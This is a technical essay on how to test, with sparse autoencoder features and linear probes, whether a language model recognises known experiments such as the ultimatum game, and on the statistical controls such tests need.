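A feature for a book may not show that the model has learned the book. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the features. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about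 as well as those for the trained models.

In one comparison, each token's input vector was replaced with fresh random noise, so that a word never had the same vector twice. The scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the features in the random models come from regularities in the text. Normally, a word enters the model as the same vector each time, and even random layers can preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find it. In one randomised Pythia-6.9B, for example, a feature was active on "Christian" both in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Someone looking for a feature for Andersen's fairy tales could easily have mistaken this one for it, although the model had learned nothing about them.

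Heap and colleagues cite two studies that did find a difference between trained and random models. In work by Bricken and colleagues, label scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models. In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained models. Heap and colleagues respond that the gap was also larger for their own smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. They add that chess differs from language, where most concepts are rare and therefore suit a sparse dictionary.

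Their results also show a difference that the label scores did not reflect. Features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features from the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues object to treating a good average label score as proof that SAEs capture what a model has learned, but they say they are not claiming that SAEs fail to do so.

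Training more than one SAE is another way to tell the two kinds of model apart. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared, with a similar direction, in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although the feature labels could still score well. It is therefore useful to check whether a recognition feature reappears in a second SAE. A feature that does may still be a word feature, since labels mentioning parts of words were fairly common even among the stable features (11%, compared with 39% among the unstable ones).

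The more direct control is to repeat the whole search on an untrained version of the model, with its own SAE. Pythia's untrained weights are public, and for other open models a researcher can randomise the weights, as Heap and colleagues did. If the best feature has a separation score of 0.8 in the trained model and 0.75 in the untrained one, most of the trained model's score probably comes from the wording of the prompts.

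If a trained model has such a feature and an untrained one doesn't, the feature comes from training, but that training may have taught the model English and something about bargaining without teaching it this particular game. A checkpoint from just before the model was trained on the relevant papers would be a closer comparison. For a famous game, such a checkpoint may not exist, because accounts of the game are probably scattered throughout the training data.

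### Games in general

Some features that Ma and colleagues examined responded to the formal framing of a problem, in phrases such as "We are given" and "The problem asks". Simulation prompts also have a recognisable style, with numbered players, listed payoffs and a request for a short answer. A feature for that style, or for games and experiments in general, would be active on both an ultimatum game and a newly invented one.

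A feature that responds to games in general can get a very high separation score if the contrast set is poorly chosen. It might score close to 1 if the known prompts are 50 established games and the unknown ones are 50 recent news stories. The control is a set of invented scenarios of the same kind, with similar numbers of players, payoffs and instructions. For example, two players might divide $10 under a rule that the money goes to the next pair after a refusal. The set should also include invented games less like the ultimatum game.

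Together with the rewritten prompts, the invented games separate three explanations:

| Prompt | Word feature | General game feature | Ultimatum game feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum game in its usual wording | active | active | active |
| The same game without the telltale words | silent | active | active |
| The telltale words in another context | active | silent | silent |
| Invented game with the telltale words | active | active | silent |

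Real features will be less tidy than this, so the comparison needs many prompts of each type.

### Wrong labels

A researcher who finds a feature by browsing labels also needs to check whether the label is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label 200 random features from each of several SAEs, using up to 15 passages per feature. GPT-4o-mini then used each label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. Average accuracy was 90% for a fully trained SAE, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 88% for a version whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

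The 90% figure probably overstates how useful the labels would be in a test of recognition. The passages that didn't activate the feature were random, and few random passages are about economics, so they would rarely expose a label that was too broad. A harder test of the labels would include passages about dictator games, auctions and salary negotiations.

Heap and colleagues show a misleading label for a feature from the trained Pythia-6.9B. A language model described the feature as covering economic concepts, growth and progress, but in all three of the top passages they show, the feature was active on "Development" in the name of a fund, authority or corporation for economic development. Someone who trusted the label might take activity on a local agency's name as a sign that the model was representing economic concepts.

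A correct label also does not establish what the feature does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model and SAE weights to work out which output tokens each feature promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. A late-layer feature that is active during an ultimatum game may therefore be making a word like "fair" more likely without identifying the game.

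Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, can test this. When Liu and Deng ablated such features, the score of the token that each feature most promoted usually changed much more than when they ablated a comparison feature active at the same position. In a simulation, a researcher could ablate the supposed recognition feature and check whether the model changes only its wording or also how much money it offers.

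### Chance finds

A feature may also fit a small contrast set by luck. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, each active on a random half of all prompts, and the contrast set has five known and five unknown prompts. The expected number of features that are active on all five known prompts and none of the unknown ones is

16,384 × (½)⁵ × (½)⁵ = 16

A dictionary of 256,000 features would contain about 250 with a perfect separation score of 1 that are unrelated to what the model knows.

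Real features are usually much rarer than this. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, the stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. If the test reads one token per prompt, features this rare will almost never produce a perfect score by chance. But if the test counts activity anywhere in a 300-token prompt, and tokens are independent, the features would be active in 73% and 42% of prompts. A dictionary of 16,384 such features would then produce about 5 perfect scores by chance at the 73% rate and 14 at the 42% rate. The true numbers would differ, because a feature that is active on one token of a text is often active on others too.

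Features are also correlated with one another, so chance finds tend to come in groups, although their expected number doesn't change. Five similar features that all pick out the known games are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence.

Using more prompts makes high scores by chance less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose each of the 16,384 features is active on a random half of prompts. With 20 known and 20 unknown prompts, probably none would get a perfect score, but one or two would still score at least 0.6, which could be mistaken for a promising result. Searching several layers and keeping the best feature makes such a mistake more likely.

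Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in practice when they looked for single features that could classify texts by properties such as sentiment, language or news topic. In one SAE, they fixed all the feature directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. Its best single features were right 70% of the time on average, the same as those of the fully trained SAE. They conclude that with tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably match a concept by chance.

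Testing the selected features on held-out prompts, as Ferrando and colleagues did with names, can filter out those that passed by chance. If the 16 features that passed by chance are tested on five new known prompts and five new unknown ones, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of another perfect score, so the expected number that pass again is about 0.016. A real recognition feature should keep most of its score. But held-out prompts don't help with the other problems. If every known game in both sets contains the word "proposer", a feature for that word will pass both times.

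### How often a positive result is right

Even a test that has passed all these controls will make some mistakes. Suppose it detects 90% of the scenarios that a model recognises (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those it doesn't recognise (its false-positive rate). If the model recognises 30 out of 100 scenarios, the test will flag 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. The share of positive results that are right is

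27 / (27 + 7) ≈ 79%

so about one in five is a false alarm. If the model recognised only 10 of the 100 scenarios, the test would flag 9 of them and 9 of the other 90, and half of its positive results would be wrong.

The base rate of recognition probably varies a lot between kinds of simulation. In the audit for *The PIMMUR Principles*, models identified the purpose of 95% of bargaining studies but only 8% of crowd movement studies. If we use those figures as rough estimates of recognition, a positive result would be correct 99% of the time for bargaining and 44% of the time for crowd movement.

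The false-positive rate is an estimate. If a researcher tests 20 invented scenarios and the feature is active on two of them, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the model recognises 30% of scenarios, the share of positive results that are correct could then be anywhere from 55% to 97%.

More invented scenarios would narrow that range. Reducing false alarms would also help more here than catching the last few recognised scenarios. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the share of positive results that are correct only from 79% to 81%, while halving the false-positive rate to 5% would increase it to 89%.

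## Why a silent feature does not show ignorance

A recognition test can miss a scenario that the model knows. If no feature activates on a little-known bargaining experiment, the model may never have learned about it. But the SAE may also have no feature for the experiment, or the feature with the right label may fail to activate on this case.

### Known concepts without features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in their largest SAE, with about 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Treating a missing feature as a sign of ignorance would therefore have been wrong for about 40% of them.

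Whether the SAE had a feature for a concept depended on how often the concept came up in the text. According to the summary in *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion features. For example, the SAE had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco but not for coffee shops or street intersections.

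Dead features don't help with coverage, and larger dictionaries had more of them:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. If we count only live features, the largest dictionary should cover concepts that occur at least once in roughly 12 million tokens.

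These figures are from 2024, and Gao and colleagues soon showed how to train large SAEs with far fewer dead features. But later work also finds that SAEs miss rare concepts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Two popular types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The best type tested recovered 43%. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar gap in image models. The SAE did not learn a feature for purple underparts, which very few birds in the photographs had.

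A little-known experiment is unlikely to have its own SAE feature. Suppose a model's training data has 10 trillion tokens and includes 200 documents that each mention the experiment ten times. That makes 2,000 mentions, or one per 5 billion tokens, so an SAE might need a dictionary with 5 billion live features to have one for the experiment. The largest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million features. Even an experiment with a thousand times as many mentions would probably not get its own feature.

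The SAE may still represent such an experiment with broader features, such as ones for auctions, students and overbidding. A general feature for familiar material, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found for names, is much easier to learn because it is active on many different things. The frequency problem is worst for the narrow features that would show which experiment the model has recognised.

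### The text used to train the SAE

An SAE learns only from the text that researchers run through the model to train it, usually a small sample compared with the model's own training data. The largest runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens of web text. In the example above, one document per 50 billion tokens describes the experiment, so a sample of this size has about a 1% chance of containing at least one.

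Muhamed and colleagues tried to solve this by training SAEs for a particular subject. They started with a general SAE for the model Gemma 2B and 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used a search tool that matches passages by meaning to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large web collection, then trained the SAE further on that text. For comparison, they separately trained the general SAE further on the full collection.

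At the same sparsity, the specialised SAE better preserved the model's ability to predict physics text, and its features covered more of the rare physics terms. But the researchers counted a term as covered if some feature made the model more likely to output it, which doesn't prove that the feature is active when the term appears in a prompt.

A second experiment tested whether specialised features are useful. A classifier trained to identify professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed gender-related features and measured accuracy for the worst-performing group, such as male nurses. Specialised SAEs trained on text retrieved with only five example biographies raised this accuracy by 12.5%.

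They also changed the training loss, because an average over all passages gives rare ones little weight. The new loss was

L(t) = (1/t) log((1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the loss on passage i, N is the number of passages, and a larger t gives more weight to the passages with the highest loss. Suppose nine common passages have a loss of 1 and one rare passage has a loss of 3. The rare passage gets 10% of the weight in ordinary training, but about 86% with t = 2. This helped the SAE to detect rare concepts, although its features became less precise.

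A social scientist could start with a few papers on bargaining and train an SAE on similar texts, ideally including descriptions of games in several styles. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on their original physics papers, the SAE improved on similar papers but got worse on physics text written as instructions, probably because it had adapted to the papers' format.

The SAE's training text should also include invented games. Otherwise the SAE might learn features for the known games only because they appear far more often, even if the model had never learned anything about them.

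### Splitting and absorption

Even a common concept may have no single feature that responds every time it appears. One reason is feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a broad one. This can happen even when the model makes no finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues using artificial data with only two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small, a simple either-or fact about position in a sentence was spread over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

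*Absorption* is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists and seems to work. Suppose a model represents "coordination game" along the direction (1, 0) and "naming game" along (0, 1). Every naming game is also a coordination game, so a naming game gives the activation (1, 1), while any other coordination game gives (1, 0).

The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. On a naming game, both features have an activation of 1, so the SAE reconstructs (1, 1) exactly and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

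However, training can lower this penalty by turning the naming game feature towards (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, its direction is then about (0.71, 0.71), and an activity of 1.41 rebuilds the whole activation without the coordination feature. The encoder can switch off the coordination feature on naming games by subtracting the activation's second entry from the first, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for other coordination games and 1 − 1 = 0 for naming games. The SAE still rebuilds everything exactly, but the penalty on naming games falls from 2 to 1.41.

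The coordination game feature is now active on every coordination game except the naming game. It would be active on 40 games in a contrast set of 50 known coordination games that included ten versions of the naming game, and could still have a separation score of 0.8. But it would be silent in a naming game simulation like the one by Flint Ashery and colleagues, and a researcher who trusted its label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognised a coordination game.

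Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in real SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature detected words that start with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was silent on "short". A feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

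Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the "starts with S" component was first removed from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore represented the first letter, and the SAE had encoded it as part of the "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger SAEs may have more of it. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a large comparison of SAEs, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features increased absorption for every type of SAE except one. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

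When the expected feature is silent, the other features that are active are worth testing as a group. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for lowercase and uppercase L, and a classifier that used both detected the letter much better than one that used a single feature. The group still has to pass a test on held-out prompts, just as a single feature does.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months of the year form a ring. Consider an SAE that can use only one feature at a time to describe a point on a circle of radius 1. With twelve evenly spaced directions, some points are 15 degrees from the nearest one, which gives an error of about 0.26. Keeping the error below 0.05 everywhere takes 63 directions. If models represent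 games by continuous properties, such as how far the players' interests conflict, a single feature might likewise cover only part of the range.

One proposed solution to absorption is an SAE that learns small groups of directions and switches whole groups on or off. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, these SAEs had less absorption than standard ones, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately in the GPT-2 comparison with matched budgets.

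### What the SAE fails to rebuild

Information about a scenario may also end up in the reconstruction error, as membership evidence did in the fine-tuning study. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, the formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error's entries, and a separate formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

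Missing features could produce this kind of predictable error. If the dictionary has no direction for a particular auction experiment, the error will point along the missing direction whenever the experiment comes up, and a linear formula can predict it from the activation. A larger dictionary might learn the missing feature, and Engels and colleagues did find that the predictable part of the error shrank as the number of features grew.

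The other part was more stubborn. In the middle layers, and with the sparsity held fixed, it stayed about the same size however many features the SAE had. New SAEs that the researchers trained on this part rebuilt it less well than the predictable part, and their features were harder to interpret. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the share of the activations' variance that an SAE with M features leaves unexplained roughly follows the curve

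0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for an SAE with 16,384 features, 22% for one with a million and 19% for one with a billion. A billion features is far outside the range that Engels and colleagues measured, but the last figure suggests that adding features may never remove most of the error.

Nobody has established what the stubborn part of the error consists of. Gao and colleagues suspected that activations have a dense, noise-like component that no short list of features can describe. They tested SAEs on pure noise and found that larger dictionaries hardly helped. According to the exponents Shi and colleagues report, doubling the number of features lowers the error on noise by about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 small's activations, leaving aside the constant term. Some of the error comes from the SAE itself. Engels and colleagues reduced the stubborn part slightly by choosing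 the active features more carefully, and somewhat more by using the output of SAEs from earlier in the model.

A small error can still affect a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of various concepts into two parts. The smaller part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. But when they replaced it with the corresponding part of another concept's representation, that other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part had this effect in only 5% of trials. The experiment shows that explaining most of the variance doesn't guarantee keeping what the model uses, though it doesn't show that SAEs miss such small but influential parts.

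Before interpreting a silent feature, a researcher should compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the simulation prompts with its error on ordinary text. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance on ordinary text but only 60% on the prompts, a silent feature is weaker evidence of ignorance than usual. A larger SAE may not help much, since Engels and colleagues found that the passages large SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that small SAEs do.

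### Different SAEs find different features

An SAE's random starting weights also affect which features it learns. In the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, on average about 75% of the features in one SAE had a close match in another. If every feature had an independent 75% chance of appearing in each SAE, a researcher who searched three SAEs would miss a given feature about 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

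Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. A feature that appears in only 5% of SAEs would be missing from all three SAEs 86% of the time. Features that rarely reappeared also tended to be active on fewer tokens, so a feature for an obscure experiment is more likely to be one of them. *Position* similarly found that, in artificial data, a feature's frequency and the size of the dictionary both affect whether SAEs learn it consistently.

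More training helps up to a point, but about 8% of features still almost never reappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens. In the older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of features almost never reappeared, but these SAEs explained less of the variance at similar sparsity (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead. They counted the features of each SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had a close one-to-one match in a similar SAE trained on 500 million tokens:

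| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than for each token. The shares are lower than those for GPT-2 partly because the two SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, and because Ghosh and colleagues required both the encoder and the decoder directions to match. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs generally preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't mean two SAEs have the same features.

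Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappear, taken together, span much the same subspace in every SAE, so they aren't just noise. For example, one SAE might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the cosine similarity between a direction in the first set and one in the second is at most 0.67. That is just below the researchers' threshold of 0.7, so none of the features would count as a match.

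A researcher who finds nothing in one SAE should therefore try several, ideally trained from different random starting weights. If only public SAEs are available, they should at least differ in size or sparsity. Testing groups of related features can also help, since a group may carry the information even if no single feature does.

Gerasimov and colleagues merged the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This is a good way to get a dependable dictionary, but it could discard the rare feature needed to search for an obscure game, so I would keep all the distinct features for that search.

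### Trying the test on scenarios the model knows

A silent feature is stronger evidence that the model doesn't know a scenario if the same test has worked on similar scenarios that the model certainly knows. Such a check is a positive control, like running a medical test on a sample known to contain the virus.

Karvonen and colleagues studied a model that had learned chess from written records of moves. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at reading properties of the board from its activations, so the model clearly represented them. But single features from the best SAE scored only 0.48 on the same properties. When the researchers combined all the features that were at least 95% precise for a property, the SAE scored 0.85 on a related measure, which is another reason to test groups of features.

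For a simulation, the model must know the control scenario, which must also be about as rare as the scenario under test. The researcher can check the model's knowledge by asking for details that nobody could guess from the rules, and can compare rarity by counting mentions of each scenario in a large public text collection, preferably the one used to train the SAE. Rarity matters because an SAE that detects the ultimatum game may still miss an obscure auction experiment, just as an SAE with a feature for London may have none for Croydon.

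The control prompts should also match the simulation prompts in length and style, and the researcher should use the same layer, token position and threshold for both. If the researcher searches for a separate feature for each game, they should also run a separate search for each control, with the same number of prompts. If they use one general recognition feature, they must not use the control prompts to choose it.

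The share of controls that the test detects is an estimate of its sensitivity. Suppose the test also wrongly flags 10% of unknown scenarios. The table gives the probability that the model knows a scenario after the test has found nothing:

| Controls detected | If it was 50% before the test | If it was 95% before the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 18% | 81% |
| 30% | 44% | 94% |

If a feature activates in only 30% of the cases where the model knows the scenario, its silence hardly changes the estimated probability that the model knows it. Even at 80%, silence can't outweigh a strong prior reason to think that the model knows the scenario. A prior probability of 95% is realistic for bargaining games, judging by the audit for *The PIMMUR Principles*.

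Using only a few controls also leaves the test's sensitivity uncertain. If the test detects 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to 94%, and the 18% in the table could be anywhere from about 6% to 33%. If the test misses most of the controls, the researcher should try a specialised SAE or a group of features and rerun the controls before drawing any conclusion about the simulation.

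## Comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes and written readouts

A researcher who has built a contrast set already has labels, and with labels there is a simpler tool than an SAE. A linear probe takes the activation x directly and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w holds one learned weight for each entry of the activation, b is an offset, and p is the estimated probability that the model knows the scenario. Training uses logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the known prompts and close to 0 on the unknown ones.

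The probe takes the whole activation as input, so it can use information that an SAE loses. In the fine-tuning example, two documents had the activations (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) and (2.0, 1.0, −0.1), and the SAE produced the same reconstruction for both. A probe with w = (0, 0, 30) and b = 0 outputs 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

A probe's many weights also make it prone to overfitting. A large model's activation has thousands of entries, and a probe with more weights than prompts can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the 100 training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept. SAE features might reduce this risk. If a handful of features carry the concept, a classifier that uses only those has far fewer weights to fit and fewer chances to pick up irrelevant differences.

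### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. In the main experiments, they read Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression to the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features. For the competing probes, they fitted logistic regression and four other standard classifiers to the raw activations.

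Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick one method per task, with and without SAE probes among the options, and then compared the test scores. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

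They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. These are realistic conditions for a test of recognition, since few experiments are well known and it is often unclear whether the model knows them. The SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

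They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. A feature for the ultimatum game could fail in the same way on a German version of the prompt.

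Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. On 60 of the tasks, this made SAE probes look much better until the probes on raw activations could also use the whole text:

| SAE probe reads | Probe on raw activations reads | SAE probe wins |
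| --- | --- | --- |
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| highest activity on any token | last token | 19.6% |
| either of these | last token or a weighted mix of all tokens | 8.7% |

The weighted mix comes from an *attention probe*, which computes

Σ aₜ(xₜ·v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σ exp(xₛ·q)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. Training sets q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe reads there. If xₜ·q is 3 for one token and 0 for two others, that token gets 91% of the weight. This would suit scenarios well, because an attention probe can learn to find the decisive rule wherever it comes in a prompt.

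In a two-week pilot project, Kantamneni and Engels found that SAEs had an advantage in some settings, but most of it disappeared when they improved the baselines. The final study covers only two models from 2024 and SAE designs up to December of that year. Newer designs did slightly better, although the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a single task, which contributed to its decision to give SAE research a lower priority. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) that were not in the training set.

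The researchers expected SAE probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse, even after the researchers trained the SAE further on conversations. Combining five or more features nearly closed the gap on familiar prompts, but these combinations transferred less well to unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe.

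Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error, since a linear probe fitted to the reconstructed activations did slightly worse than one fitted to the originals. To explain the rest, Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model. In that case, the SAE would correctly lack a feature for it, and the linear probe would be combining many related concepts.

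Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in a comment on the post that the experiment provides little evidence about SAEs in particular, because even an SAE that perfectly decomposed activations into human concepts might not produce classifiers that transfer better. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. The SAE might have found the model's concept, whereas a linear probe is fitted to the dataset's.

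In simulations, the researcher chooses the category "published experiment". A linear probe may separate published from invented games by adding up signs of academic prose, money and numbered players, even if the model never represents a game as published. A high score shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the groups apart, but not that the model uses it. Probes therefore need the steering and ablation tests as much as features do.

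### Transfer between kinds of question

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether the chat version of Gemma 2 can answer a question from the given text or from what it already knows, a concept closer to prior knowledge. They took 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of reading passages with questions, some of which have no answer. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 features for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and trained linear probes on the same data.

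On other SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. Neither was reliable on other material. In the later of the two layers tested, the probe and several features did well at telling solvable equations from ones with an unknown variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of reading questions, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that how well the features transfer ranges from almost random to better than the probes.

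One of their datasets uses names similar to those Ferrando and colleagues tested. Each prompt mentions an article about either a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or a person called Tania Scott, and asks whether the model knows their age. In the later layer, the linear probe did badly on these prompts, while a few features did considerably better. In the earlier layer, the probe and nearly all the selected features failed. That layer contained other features that worked well on celebrities, but the search missed them because it used only SQuAD.

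Adding more features to the classifier improved results on SQuAD but not elsewhere. A search that uses only bargaining games could therefore pick a feature that fails on conformity studies, even when a better one is available. Researchers should include several kinds of experiment in the contrast set, whether they are choosing features or training a probe, and save at least one kind for the final test.

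### Synthetic and real messages at Rakuten

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company with an interest in the result. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes its filter for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B and classifies every token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

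The SAE probes lost much less accuracy than the probes on raw activations when Goodfire moved from synthetic to real messages. They also did better than attention probes. But a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes when a prediction had to mark exactly the right tokens, and better when a partial match was enough.

Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in other studies, and the task required a decision about each token instead of the whole text. The dictionary was fairly small, with 32,768 features, so it may have had less feature splitting. Japanese may have mattered too, because the probe on raw activations did better than the SAE probe on synthetic English data.

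The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE. Both main probes used decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a single entry usually mixes several concepts. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier worked best for each method, so the choice of classifier is unlikely to be the full explanation.

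When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe that read the same model's activations. Part of this gap must come from training, since the probe had learned from labelled examples what counted as a match. But the gap still shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to the information in its activations.

In a test of recognition, a contrast set of short, tidy descriptions would correspond to Rakuten's synthetic data, and prompts from working simulations, full of formatting instructions and invented personalities, would correspond to its real data. Once the activations are saved, fitting an SAE probe as well as a linear one takes little extra work, and testing both on a few dozen labelled prompts from real simulations would show which transfers better.

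### Finding concepts to label

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from cases where researchers started with a concept, such as basketball players, and looked for it. Many methods do this well. There are fewer good alternatives to SAEs when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, chose the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including asking a language model for hypotheses directly.

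An unreliable feature does less damage here than in a detector, because once someone has the idea that protests matter, they can mark which headlines mention protests and check the effect without using the SAE again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction isn't absolute and that SAEs have also had some success with known concepts.

Before testing whether a model recognises a known concept, such as the ultimatum game, a researcher may do better to ask what kind of situation the model represents the prompt as. The researcher could compare the sparse autoencoder features active on a simulation prompt with those active on invented games in the same format. This might reveal features for charity appeals, exam questions or game shows, which nobody would have thought to train a probe for. If a feature for charity appeals appeared, the next step would be to write prompts with and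 without a charitable element, train a probe on them, and see whether changing the model's representation of charity changes the players' offers.

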